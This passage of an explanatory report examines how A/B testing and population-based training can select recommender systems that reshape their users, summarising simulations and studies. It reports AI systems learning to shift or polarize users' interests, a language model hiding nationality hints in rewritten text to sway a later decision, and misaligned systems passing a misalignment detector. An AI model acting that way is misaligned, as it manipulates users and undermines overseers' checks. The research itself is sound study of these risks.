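| Netflix plays | 2 | 0.27 | 56 |
| Worked example (τ = σ) | 1.4 | 0.22 | 85 |
| Very noisy retention metric | 1.0 | 0.03 | 4,300 |

Selecting on the noisy retention metric would move the trait by only 0.15 standard deviations per round, even if the trait correlated perfectly with it (ρ = 1). That is half as far as selecting on clicks would move a trait whose correlation with clicks is 0.2. Direct selection on retention is therefore weak in tests of ordinary size, so long-term pressure has to come mainly from very large tests or from surrogates that predict retention well.

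Companies can improve their surrogates by pooling many tests. Chou and colleagues compared rules for picking winners by estimating how much each would have raised Netflix's main metric over 123 past tests. Using the same users to pick a winner and measure its effect would have introduced a winner's curse that more tests would not have removed. Such an estimate can favour a surrogate that rewards clickbait, because engaged users tend to stay subscribed even though clickbait does not cause them to stay. The team therefore picked each winner with one group of users and measured its effect with another. A rule based on a new surrogate raised the estimated total gain by 33%, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, and Netflix adopted it. Choosing the rule was itself an outer-loop step that drew on more evidence about the main metric than any single test contains.

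Chou's 2026 method combines the early signal with the main metric, giving the main metric more weight in larger tests. In the Netflix programme, the best weight on plays, the main metric, was zero below about 2 million users per arm, 48% at 5 million and about 90% at 25 million. So a company with more users can select more directly on outcomes that are hard to measure.

The way a company scores its tests also affects which candidates it gets. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, describes a part of Amazon's site where teams used to receive credit for the raw measured effects of their launches. Raw scores reward luck, so a team can do well by running many imprecise tests of timid ideas. In 2024 the managers began to shrink each result towards the average of past effects, by more when the test was noisier. In this section's notation, with μ for that average:

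score = μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (measured effect − μ)

Kessler compared five-month periods before and after the change. The later period had about 15% fewer tests, standard errors more than 30% lower, and a ratio of τ to σ more than twice as high. The launch criteria changed at the same time, so the scoring rule may not explain all of this, though another part of the site that kept raw scores showed no such improvement. Better statistics also strengthen selection on traits correlated with the metric, including unwanted ones. If the ratio rose from 0.5 to 1, each choice among ten candidates would push such a trait 58% harder.

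Kessler's model also suggests that as AI makes tests cheaper, teams under raw scoring will run more tests and try less ambitious ideas, until the results are almost pure noise. The number of candidates alone is therefore a poor guide to how strong the selection is.

### How much information a choice carries

Information theory sets another limit. Choosing one of n candidates supplies at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates and 3.3 bits for ten. In terms of probability, a property can be at most n times as likely in the winner as in a typical candidate. A thousand choices among ten candidates supply at most 3,322 bits, about as much as 415 characters of plain text.

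Measurement error reduces the information in a launch-or-drop decision. When true effects and measurement errors have equal standard deviations (τ = σ), the sign of a measured effect is right 75% of the time, so the decision provides only 0.19 bits about whether the change is an improvement. It provides even less about an unmeasured trait. If true effects on the metric and the trait have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, about 54.5% of launched changes would move the trait in the favoured direction.

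Gradient training, the usual method in the inner loop, takes in far more information. At each step it calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts them all. If each of the 3 billion examples behind Pinterest's 2023 ranking model contributed a hundredth of a bit, one training run would absorb 30 million bits, about 9,000 times as much as the thousand choices. Selection among finished models is much too slow to build a detailed strategy for influencing users into millions of parameters.

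A few bits of selection can still have a large effect on users when the candidates differ in influential settings. Choosing the feed's boost from 16 possible values takes 4 bits, and choosing ten ranking weights with 16 possible values each takes 40. The forum post that estimated that A/B testing provides one bit per proposed update was right that the amount of information is small, but that doesn't limit the size of the effect.

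Most of the information in a good candidate comes from the people or software that proposed it. A random change to a program's code would almost always do nothing or break something. Dmitriev (2016), in slides on Microsoft's experiments, reports that about a third of tested ideas produced a significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm, with a lower success rate at Bing. Engineers could not reliably predict which ideas would work, but they had already narrowed an enormous range of possible programs to a list short enough to test. If someone on the team suspects that more notifications or more emotional videos will bring people back, the test only has to confirm it.

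Besides learning which arm won, engineers see the measured effect of every arm, often on many metrics, and use these results to decide what to try next. When τ = σ, each measured effect carries half a bit of information about the true effect, so the results of ten arms carry 5 bits, compared with 3.3 bits from knowing only which arm won. For a metric as sensitive as Netflix's clicks, each arm supplies about 3.6 bits.

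### Selecting on a measure and training on it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, makes a related argument about tests for bad behaviour. In its hypothetical example, developers' training ideas produce an aligned AI, one that behaves as they intend, 10% of the time. Their test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones.

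If the developers add the test to the training objective, a misaligned system can learn to pass with only a slight change in its parameters. The post estimates that the chance of alignment would stay near 10%. If they instead keep the test out of training, discard every system that fails and start again with another idea, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The post concludes that using a measure only for selection is qualitatively different from training on it, and much less likely to produce misaligned systems that pass the test.

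This holds for a single choice, and it fits the information limit. In the post's example, 18% of systems pass, so finding one that does takes about 2.5 bits of selection. But the argument assumes that every attempt draws from the same mixture of ideas. According to the post, real developers instead use earlier scores to guide their search and usually want the highest score they can get, though validation is still closer to random sampling than to gradient training. One commenter objects that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps less.

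Recommender companies build on their winners, as Pinterest did when it extended TransAct beyond the Homefeed. An invented example shows what such copying could do over many rounds. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 are good for users and pass a retention test 90% of the time, and 899 are bad and pass 10% of the time. The remaining idea exploits a flaw in the test, perhaps by creating a habit that users regret, and always passes. Each new round tests copies of the ideas that passed the previous round, in the same proportions.

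| Rounds of selection | Good ideas | Exploiting ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 44 | 49% | 51% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

In the first few rounds, selection works even better than the forum post suggests, because it removes ordinary bad ideas quickly. The exploiting idea has only a slight advantage over the good ones, but the advantage compounds. New ideas from outside would slow its spread, but in this example they would have to make up at least half of every round to keep it rare. So the post's conclusion doesn't extend to thousands of rounds of copying, even if selection in each round is very mild.

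A company can also move a measure from the outer loop into the inner one. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, rejects a strict division between validation and training measures, since ordinary training objectives already contain many partial stand-ins for what developers want. One example is Pinterest's label for shallow closeups, which engineers adjusted after seeing its effect on retention. Choosing the label's cut-off time takes a few bits of selection, but once the label is in the loss, gradient training fits every parameter to it.

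## Simulated experiments with population-based training

An outer loop can choose a ranking weight with a few bits of selection. The direct evidence that it can also make a myopic learner act for later gain comes from three small simulations that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had presented the idea with one simple test environment. The 2020 simulations are two minimal tests and a toy model of a news site, and each compares the same myopic learners with and without population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop.

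### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT as a way to tune *hyperparameters*. These are the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. PBT trains many learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains separately for a fixed number of inner-loop steps, called the interval (T).
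2. The algorithm ranks the learners by a score.
3. It overwrites the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, parameters and hyperparameters included.
4. It changes the hyperparameters at random, for instance by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumes.

The score used to rank learners can differ from the quantity that training improves. Jaderberg and his co-workers illustrate this with two learners whose goal is to maximize 1.2 − (a² + b²), which is highest when a and b are both zero. One learner trained on a formula that counted only a, the other on a formula that counted only b, and both started with a = b = 0.9. When they trained separately, each reduced only one of the two numbers to zero and got stuck at a score of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly altered its own formula, the pair reached the maximum,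 and most of the improvement came from the copying. The full goal was used only to rank the learners.

Population-based training also works on practical problems. When researchers ranked translation models by BLEU, a measure of translation quality that ordinary training usually can't optimize directly, the score on test sentences rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

Krueger and colleagues chose PBT because it has more control over learners than most outer loops do. It copies parameters directly, whereas most tuning methods affect them only through hyperparameters. It also acts many times during a single training run.

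### A prediction test

The first test is a supervised learning task. At every step the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, without any input, and training reduces the squared error of its predictions. Both numbers have a mean of zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is normally σ², but it drops to zero whenever the learner's previous prediction for y₂ was above 0.5.

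For any single step, the best prediction is zero for both numbers. Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the average squared error on y₂ but removes σ² from the error on y₁ one step later. If σ² were 1, a learner that always predicted just above 0.5 for y₂ would have a total error of 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for one that always predicted zero. This creates an incentive to make a deliberately bad prediction now to make the next step easier.

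Gradient training doesn't respond to this incentive. It compares each prediction with its target, which on average pulls the prediction for y₂ back towards zero. Learners trained only this way passed the test. Krueger and his co-authors then added PBT, which tuned the learning rate and ranked learners by their error on the last step of each interval. With large populations, many learners failed the test by predicting more than 0.5 for y₂.

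### A dilemma against one's past self

The second test uses reinforcement learning and borrows the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In the usual game, two players each choose to *cooperate* or *defect*. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here a single learner plays against its own previous action, with these rewards:

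| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the reward by 1/2 on the current step and raises it by 1 on the next. A learner that cooperates with a fixed probability p therefore earns an average of (p − 1)/2 per step, ranging from −1/2 if it always defects (p = 0) to 0 if it always cooperates (p = 1).

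The learner has one parameter, which sets its probability of defecting. It trains with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when reward follows it. The *discount factor*, the weight given to later rewards, is zero, so REINFORCE credits each action only with the reward on the same step. The designers want the learner to defect, because a truly myopic learner would. Learners trained without PBT almost always defected.

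With PBT, learners often came to cooperate, even though PBT tuned only the learning rate and no setting that would lengthen the learner's time horizon. Krueger and colleagues ran populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners with several intervals and found that cooperation needed a sufficiently large population and a short interval.

They expected both effects. A shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to act before REINFORCE pushes the learners back towards defecting. A larger population is more likely to include unusual learners for PBT to copy. For example, the starting parameters are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which gives about 1.4% of learners a 90% or higher chance of cooperating at the outset. A population of 1,000 will therefore have about 14 such learners, while a population of 10 will usually have none.

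The team also varied how cooperating affected the reward on the current step. If cooperating leaves that reward unchanged or raises it, a myopic learner has no reason to avoid cooperating, so cooperation is not evidence of hidden incentives. These versions served as baselines for distinguishing a real bias towards long-term behaviour from randomness or poor training.

### Why one step's reward was enough

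The simplest explanation for the cooperation, that PBT evaluates learners over a longer period than REINFORCE does, doesn't account for every result. At an interval of 10, for example, a learner's last reward does depend partly on what it did earlier in the interval. But PBT also produced cooperation at an interval of 1, when it ranked learners after every step by that step's reward alone, so its horizon was no longer than the learner's own.

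Krueger and colleagues explain this result by a correlation between a learner's current and past behaviour. A learner's parameter hardly changes between steps, so one that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too. It is therefore likely to be in the favourable state that its earlier cooperation created. Because the reward for a single step depends on that state, it also reflects the learner's past behaviour.

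Suppose half of a large population cooperates 90% of the time and half cooperates 10% of the time, and that every learner has followed its policy for a while. In both groups, 9% of learners have just cooperated and now defect, which earns the top reward of 1/2, and another 9% get the lowest reward, −1. But 81% of the mostly cooperative learners get 0, while 81% of the mostly defecting ones get −1/2. As a result, about 77% of the top fifth are mostly cooperative learners and about 77% of the bottom fifth are mostly defecting ones. One round of copying raises the mostly cooperative share of the population from 50% to 61%.

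A smaller example shows what happens when defection appears in a cooperative population. Krueger and his co-authors imagine five learners with an interval of 1 and no inner loop. All five have been cooperating when learner A switches to defecting. One-fifth of the population is a single learner, so PBT makes one replacement per step. It copies a learner's policy but leaves the state of each environment as it was. The authors describe the first two steps and expect the pattern to repeat, but applying the rules for longer removes defection altogether:

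| Step | A's reward | B's reward | Each other learner's reward | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | B becomes a defector, copied from A |
| 2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A is overwritten by B, and both still defect |
| 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | A becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | A is overwritten by another cooperator |
| 5 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | B becomes a cooperator |
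| 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 | B is overwritten by another cooperator |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Everyone cooperates again |

Defection increases reward once in each environment, then leaves that environment in a bad state. The defecting policy spreads for one round because B's earlier cooperation left B's environment in a good state. After that, both of the policy's environments are in a bad state, and it falls to the bottom of the ranking.

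In the reverse case, four learners always defect and a fifth starts to cooperate. The cooperator earns −1 on its first step and ranks last, so at an interval of 1, PBT overwrites it with a defector. At this interval, PBT can preserve cooperation that is already common but can't easily start it from a single cooperator. At an interval of 2, the cooperator would have reached a reward of 0 by the time of the ranking, compared with −1/2 for the defectors, and PBT would copy it.

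The correlation depends on each learner staying in an environment it has already shaped. For a recommender, the equivalent would be an audience that has used one version long enough to be changed by it. A brief comparison of such audiences could favour a version because of changes it made to its audience much earlier.

### Two control experiments

PBT has a longer horizon and is sensitive to this correlation. To see whether either property would be enough by itself, Krueger and his co-authors tested two algorithms that each have only one of them.

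The first control kept the myopic learner and replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE algorithm as the outer loop, which adjusted the parameter to raise total reward over the whole interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than 1, as one would expect if the longer horizon was the cause. Cooperation was also more common at an interval of 100 than at 10, whereas under PBT it was more common at shorter intervals. At an interval of 1, the outer loop made the learners defect sooner.

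The second control had no outer loop and used *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. The discount factor was again zero, and the learner picked an action at random 10% of the time. Each estimate was the average of the rewards that had followed that action, regardless of the state.

In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and its estimates for cooperating and defecting both hovered around −0.07. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate overtakes the one for cooperating, the learner defects repeatedly. The first defection earns 1/2 and each one after that earns −1/2, so the estimate soon falls and the learner returns to cooperating. In the paper's examples, cooperation stayed at 80% to 90%. Runs of 50,000 steps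 instead of 3,000 showed no sign of the pattern ending. In the other 20 runs, the learner settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

This result depended on a special start, in which the experimenters set the first state to "cooperated" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2. Without such a start, the Q-learner always learned to defect. The control shows that a correlation can sustain far-sighted behaviour in an algorithm with a discount factor of zero, but it isn't evidence that this happens often.

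Together, the controls make it plausible that an outer loop with a longer horizon and a correlation can each reveal the incentive without the other. The controls don't show how much each contributed to the results with PBT.

### The news simulation

Both tests reward one obvious sacrifice. The third simulation applies PBT to a setting closer to a recommender, where a learner can influence its audience in many ways.

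The model has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty gₓ, which determines how often users of that type visit, and an interest Wₓᵧ in each article type y. The recommender is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units and roughly 2,000 parameters. It takes the visitor's type as input and predicts which article the visitor will click.

At every step, the simulation draws a visitor at random, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender puts an article of some type r in the top position, and the visitor clicks an article, with more interesting types more likely. The simulation then updates the visitor's loyalty and interests:

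new gₓ = gₓ + 0.03 × Wₓᵣ

new Wₓᵣ = Wₓᵣ + 0.003, after which all the interests of type x are rescaled so that their squares add up to 1

Under the first rule, users visit more often when the top article interests them, and can visit less often when it doesn't. The chance of a visit is proportional to the exponential of loyalty, so a user type with an interest of 1 in the top article becomes about 3% more likely to appear, relative to the other types, after each visit. The second rule increases interest in whatever the recommender puts on top, even if the visitor didn't click it, and the rescaling shrinks other interests.

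Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders in 20 copies of this environment, which began with identical users and then developed separately. Every 10 steps, PBT ranked the recommenders by prediction accuracy and overwrote weak ones with copies of accurate ones. It did not change hyperparameters. The team repeated the experiment 20 times, using matching random seeds for the runs with and without PBT.

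With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests also changed earlier, faster and by more in total. The mix of users changed faster too. A single user type typically made up almost the entire audience after a few hundred steps.

The faster drift could be a side effect of accuracy, since an accurate recommender tends to rank a person's favourite kind of article first, which in this simulation strengthens that preference. The authors therefore compare the amount of change at equal levels of accuracy. At low accuracy, PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training. Above 60% accuracy, it was associated with more change, both in users' interests and in the mix of users. The authors infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

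The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because accuracy partly results from the drift. Users who like one kind of article are easier to predict, and so is an audience made up of one type of user. Two recommenders with the same accuracy may also have reached it at different times and with audiences that had different histories. Selection for audience change would produce a difference like the one above 60%, but these other factors could account for some of it.

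The paper's published rules also don't quite match its results. In its formula, the chance of a click depends on the exponential of interest, and the squares of a user's 10 interests add up to 1. Under these rules, even the most predictable user would click their favourite article type only about 24% of the time, so no recommender could reach 60% accuracy. Presumably, either the program that produced the results scaled the interests before drawing clicks, or the experiment used a different measure of accuracy.

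The size of the effect depends on how fast loyalty and interests change. The results held only if the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users could change faster than their interests. The authors suspect that interests must change smoothly for the outer loop to take advantage of them, since a change in interests forces a recommender to relearn its predictions. They chose these rates of change and did not estimate them from real readers, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how much an outer loop would change the audience of a real news site.

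### Moving learners between environments

If a learner benefits from its own earlier actions because it stays in the same environment, moving it should remove the benefit. *Context swapping* therefore runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. When there are more copies than steps between PBT rankings, no learner returns to an environment before PBT ranks the population.

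With context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the dilemma still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Since PBT ranks learners against each other, cooperating now lowers a learner's own score and raises a competitor's. Context swapping reduced undesired behaviour in both minimal tests to nearly the level seen without PBT. In every run, it also prevented the Q-learner from settling on cooperation.

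The one exception was with only 10 learners and an interval of 1, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why. Chance may contribute, since Jaderberg and colleagues found that PBT results vary more with populations of 10 or fewer.

In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under PBT, even though the set-up met the condition, with 20 environments and an interval of 10. Without PBT, it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues point out that the audiences diverge, so the right prediction in one environment may be wrong in the next. In the dilemma, by contrast, every environment is always in one of the same two states and follows the same rules.

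### What later work has repeated

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reused the news simulation with PBT every 10 steps. Their runs lasted 2,000 steps, enough for 200 rounds of selection, with 100 random seeds per condition. They kept PBT and changed the score it used to rank recommenders, rather than repeating the original comparison between training with and without PBT.

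In one version, the researchers scored each recommender as if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, so it could not improve its ranking by making interests more predictable. In two other versions, they used estimates of how interests would have developed without the recommender's influence. All three versions slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. The mix of users changed about as much as before, which the researchers intended because they considered it legitimate to build loyalty through good recommendations.

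Removing the reward for changed interests from the ranking reduced the drift, even though the recommenders still learned by gradient descent and PBT still copied the winners. This is better evidence for an effect of selection than the comparison at equal accuracy. At least in this simulation, part of the drift came from what the outer loop selected for.

Another part of the drift had nothing to do with selection. Interests drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users always grow fonder of what they see. Recommenders with the altered scores also still changed interests as a by-product of showing users what they liked. The total drift in such an experiment is therefore a poor measure of the pressure from the outer loop, which can be measured only by comparing the drift under two selection methods.

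Farquhar and colleagues tried context swapping again. It slowed the drift at first, because recommenders learned more slowly when their audience changed at every step, but later it led to more drift than ordinary PBT. Training on many audiences reduced overfitting, which made the recommenders more accurate, and more accurate recommenders strengthen favourites faster. The researchers add that each learner eventually returns to every environment, so swapping can weaken the incentive to invest in one but not remove it.

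Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that the 2020 experiments' use of PBT with simple neural networks doesn't represent the most advanced recommenders, which use deep reinforcement learning. In their own simulation of political content, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because polarized users responded more reliably to later ones.

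That recommender had an explicit incentive to change its users because its objective counted future engagement. The result supports the worry about far-sighted recommenders, but it doesn't show whether selection can produce similar behaviour in short-sighted ones. A learner that ignores the future is the right choice for testing this, because the effect of the outer loop would be hard to separate from a long-horizon deep reinforcement learner's own incentive.

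The objection is stronger when it is about scale. The learner in the dilemma has one parameter, and the news recommender has about 2,000, with 20 copies competing in a world with only 10 kinds of people. None of these experiments shows how the effect changes as models grow while the number of competing versions stays small.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used much larger models but tested a different way for outcomes to shape behaviour. The researchers trained language models to process loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

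Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The hints did not develop under myopic training, in which the researchers trained each step only on its own immediate reward. But when they scored the rewriting step using the loan decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the hints came back, even though the training was still myopic.

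In the loan experiment, the later outcome affected the learner through its training reward, whereas the PBT experiments used it to choose which learners to copy. The loan experiment has no competing population, so it does not show whether selection alone would be enough to produce such hints in a model of that size.

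## How population-based training compares with a production pipeline

In simulations, population-based training can lead myopic learners to act for later gain, but companies use a different outer loop of A/B tests and launches. The last column of the table shows how each difference changes the pressure on a pipeline to alter its users.

| Feature | PBT in the 2020 experiments | Production pipeline | Pressure in production |
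|---|---|---|---|
| What passes to the next round | Learned parameters, plus the learning rate in two tests | Code, settings and labels, sometimes parameters | Weaker on learned behaviour, more lasting on settings |
| Rounds of selection | Many within one training run | Usually one decision per candidate | Weaker |
| Rivals | 10 to 1,000 learners | Usually a few arms | Weaker |
| Effects compared with noise | Large | Often tiny | Weaker |
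| Source of variants | Chance | Engineers and AI agents who study past results | Stronger |
| Metric | The learner's own accuracy or reward | Often another measure, such as retention | Stronger towards return visits, weaker towards predictability |
| Checks before copying | None | Guardrail metrics and human review | Weaker |
| Users | Each learner keeps its own | Each arm keeps its own until the test ends | Weaker for slow effects |
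| Training data | Each learner uses its own | Arms usually share logs | Usually weaker, sometimes reversed |

### What a launch passes on

In the news simulation, PBT copied only parameters. Pinterest's retraining from scratch does almost the reverse, keeping the winner's settings and discarding its parameters.

In one experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues tested copying parameters and copying hyperparameters separately. Copying parameters alone helped somewhat, but the full method, which also copied and adjusted hyperparameters, did best. A pipeline that copies only hyperparameters therefore misses some of PBT's benefit.

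Some production pipelines do pass parameters from one model to the next. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a cycle in which each new model starts from the previous one and trains on the latest data. Launching a model can then preserve its learned behaviour, although later training on immediate responses may gradually erase that behaviour.

Settings last longer in a production pipeline because the inner loop doesn't change them. In the dilemma experiment, REINFORCE and PBT acted on the same parameter, so REINFORCE kept undoing the cooperation that PBT selected. Training a click model doesn't push a ranking weight back to its old value, so a company can choose the weight in one test, keep it for months, and start the next test from there.

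In an example of this kind of tuning from Wang and colleagues at YouTube, an AI agent adjusted four numbers in the formula for the ranking model's reward. It had no offline score for them and relied entirely on live metrics. Within two weeks it found a combination that raised the site-wide metric by 0.05% and the metric for that part of the site by 0.21%. Engineers had tried for several months to raise both and failed. The reward formula defines the model's training goal, so these four numbers affect all later training.

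### Fewer rounds, better candidates

The longer version of the news simulation had 200 rounds of selection in one training run. A production candidate usually goes through one launch decision, with few direct rivals. AI agents have increased the number of attempts. YouTube's system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with 1 to 10 for human engineers.

In the dilemma experiment, population-based training needed a large population because cooperation arose only by chance. YouTube's agent instead searches usage logs for signals that accompany long-term engagement and writes them into the reward. It also receives a journal of past trials and looks for candidates similar to those that did well with users. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this history by having agents propose 70 optimizer changes per run. The agents reached an average normalized loss of −0.84 with the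 full journal and 1.05 without any history, where lower is better.

A few well-informed proposals can therefore replace many random ones. They also strengthen the pressure more directly, because even before any test begins, the agent is looking for changes that bring people back. However, *RecHarness* (2026) argues that agents with complete freedom spread their trials too widely, which is wasteful when every trial uses a lot of resources and gives noisy results. YouTube's agent had the opposite problem of making overly small changes, such as moving a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11, until it was instructed to innovate.

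Noise obscures the effects of selection less in PBT than in a production pipeline. In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.4 more per step than one that cooperates 10% of the time. The reward for a single step has a standard deviation of about 0.34, so even one step is informative. At YouTube, a new reward formula raised the site-wide metric by 0.05%, with a standard error of about 0.015%. If a tenth of that gain came from changes in users, that part would be only a third of the standard error.

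Selecting on retention, however, puts more direct pressure on users' habits than selecting on accuracy. PBT ranked news recommenders by accuracy, so it favoured those whose audiences were easy to predict. A company that selects on retention favours any change that makes people return, even if it makes them harder to predict.

That pressure builds up only while the goal stays the same. *AgentX* reports that industrial targets shift with business objectives, traffic and platform constraints, and that guardrails or human reviewers can stop a deployment. These checks weaken the pressure to change users only if they can detect the change. A guardrail on loading time, for example, would not detect that users had formed a new habit.

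PBT also favors short-term gains more than the 2020 results may suggest. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that PBT lowers the learning rate from the start of training because this improves performance immediately, even though keeping it high for longer often gives a better final model. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) attributes this greediness to PBT overwriting many learners before a slower strategy can succeed. In the dilemma, the benefit of cooperating came on the very next step. But if a user's habit took six weeks to form, a model that Pinterest retrains twice a week would go through 12 rounds of training in the meantime.

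### Reassigning users between tests

In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, each learner kept its own audience, so if it made its users easier to predict, its score improved at every later ranking. An A/B test creates the same situation for a few weeks, because users in each arm see only that arm's version and any change in their behaviour counts towards its result.

When a test ends, companies usually assign users to new random groups for the next one. This spreads the users whom a version changed evenly across the new arms, so the version's successor benefits from them no more than its rival does. Context swapping similarly removes the reward for changing an audience in ways that improve later results. But it moves a learner to a different audience after every step, while an arm in an A/B test keeps its users until the test ends, so a company would have to reassign users every day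 or so to get a similar result.

Ordinary reassignment thus hides only effects that take longer than one test to appear. Suppose a version brings people back more often after six weeks of continuous use. If a company ran three two-week tests in a row and randomly split users in half each time, only one user in eight would see the version for all six weeks. Each test would also begin with two groups that had the same mix of past exposure. None of the tests would show the benefit.

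A production pipeline does not always resemble population-based training (PBT) with context swapping. For example, a six-month test with fixed groups works like PBT with a six-month interval and no swapping, so it can reward any change that appears within those months.

Staged rollouts also extend exposure for some users. Companies often give a new version to a small group and then enlarge the group in steps. If the early users keep the version, their tastes and habits have longer to change. Suppose the version reaches 1% of users for two weeks, 10% for the next two, and 50% for two more. At the end, one in 50 of the people who have it will have used it for six weeks, but the average will be about two and a half weeks. A result averaged over the whole group will therefore mostly reflect short exposure.

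A launch is the most important exception. When PBT overwrites a losing learner, the winner's copy takes over the loser's audience. A company that launches a winning version moves almost all its users to it at once, as Pinterest did with TransAct. The winning version then shapes the whole population, and every later candidate has to work with users that version has shaped.

Reassignment can't undo this because it shuffles people without restoring their old tastes. The earlier winner gets no credit for changing their tastes, but the changed tastes influence which candidate wins next, as in the feed example.

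### When arms learn from each other

Each learner in the news simulation trained only on its own audience's responses. But companies normally pool the logs from all arms into one training set, because more data makes better models and separate training costs more. As a result, each arm's model learns partly from users in other arms. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

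Si explains the mechanism using the example of a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of the predicted chance that a user finishes the video and the predicted time the user will spend on it. If one arm gives less weight to finishing, it shows more long videos. Records of those videos enter the shared training set and change the predictions for both arms. Users in the other arm may then see different videos even though nobody has changed that arm's settings.

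In Si's simulation, each test had 1.28 million users, and one version gave finishing a video a weight of 10 while the other gave it a weight of 9. The lower weight should lead to fewer short videos, more viewing time and fewer finished videos. When the versions shared data, the estimated effect on the share of short videos was off by 1.8 percentage points on average. The errors on all three metrics were in the opposite direction to the expected change, so the versions looked more alike than they were.

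Training each arm only on its own records cut the error on short videos to 0.3 points, but the estimates varied about seven times as much from test to test. When both arms had identical settings, this method found a significant difference in the share of short videos in 94% of tests, far above the intended 5%. Models that train separately can drift apart by chance. PBT can benefit from a lucky drift because it copies the parameters that did well, but a company that copies only the settings has chosen them based on a chance difference.

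Si's solution is to train a second model that estimates which arm each record likely came from. Each arm then gives more weight to records its own version would tend to produce. This reduced the error to 0.2 points, with much less variation than full separation.

Suppose that in the feed example, half of all users are in an arm with a boost of 0.1 and half are in an arm with no boost, while one model estimates the average taste for sensational items across both arms. As the first group grows fonder of these items, the estimate rises and the second group sees more of them too. Once tastes settle, the boosted arm leads by 0.0033 in engagement, compared with 0.0044 if each arm's model trained only on that arm's data. Sharing data reduces the measured advantage by a quarter, but the best boost is still 0.1. A model that learned each person's taste from that person's own history would carry less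 of the effect from one arm to the other.

The error can be worse for a version that explores by showing people unfamiliar items to find out whether they like them. Only the exploring arm loses some clicks now, but if the arms share logs, every arm learns from the results.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each version in an A/B test as an algorithm that chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far. By itself it can get stuck on a poor option, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores enough, its expected losses stop growing, while the explorer's continue to rise slowly. The test then favours the greedy algorithm, even though it would do much worse than the explorer if the company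 launched it for everyone.

This distorts the comparison because the test penalizes a version for exploring. If the worse algorithm instead explores too much, the test ranks the two correctly. Li and colleagues suggest checking during staged rollouts whether the average result for all users falls as more of them get the apparent winner. If it does, that version may depend on its rival's exploration.

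Brennan and colleagues found signs of such a leak in a test on a global recommender system. In a quarter of the test countries, the new version promoted recently published content. Users in countries that kept the old version also watched or read more of this content where their interests overlapped strongly with those of users in the treated countries. Within the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. The leak therefore seems to have run mainly from the treated countries to the others, although the analysis compares countries before and during the test and can't rule out every other cause.

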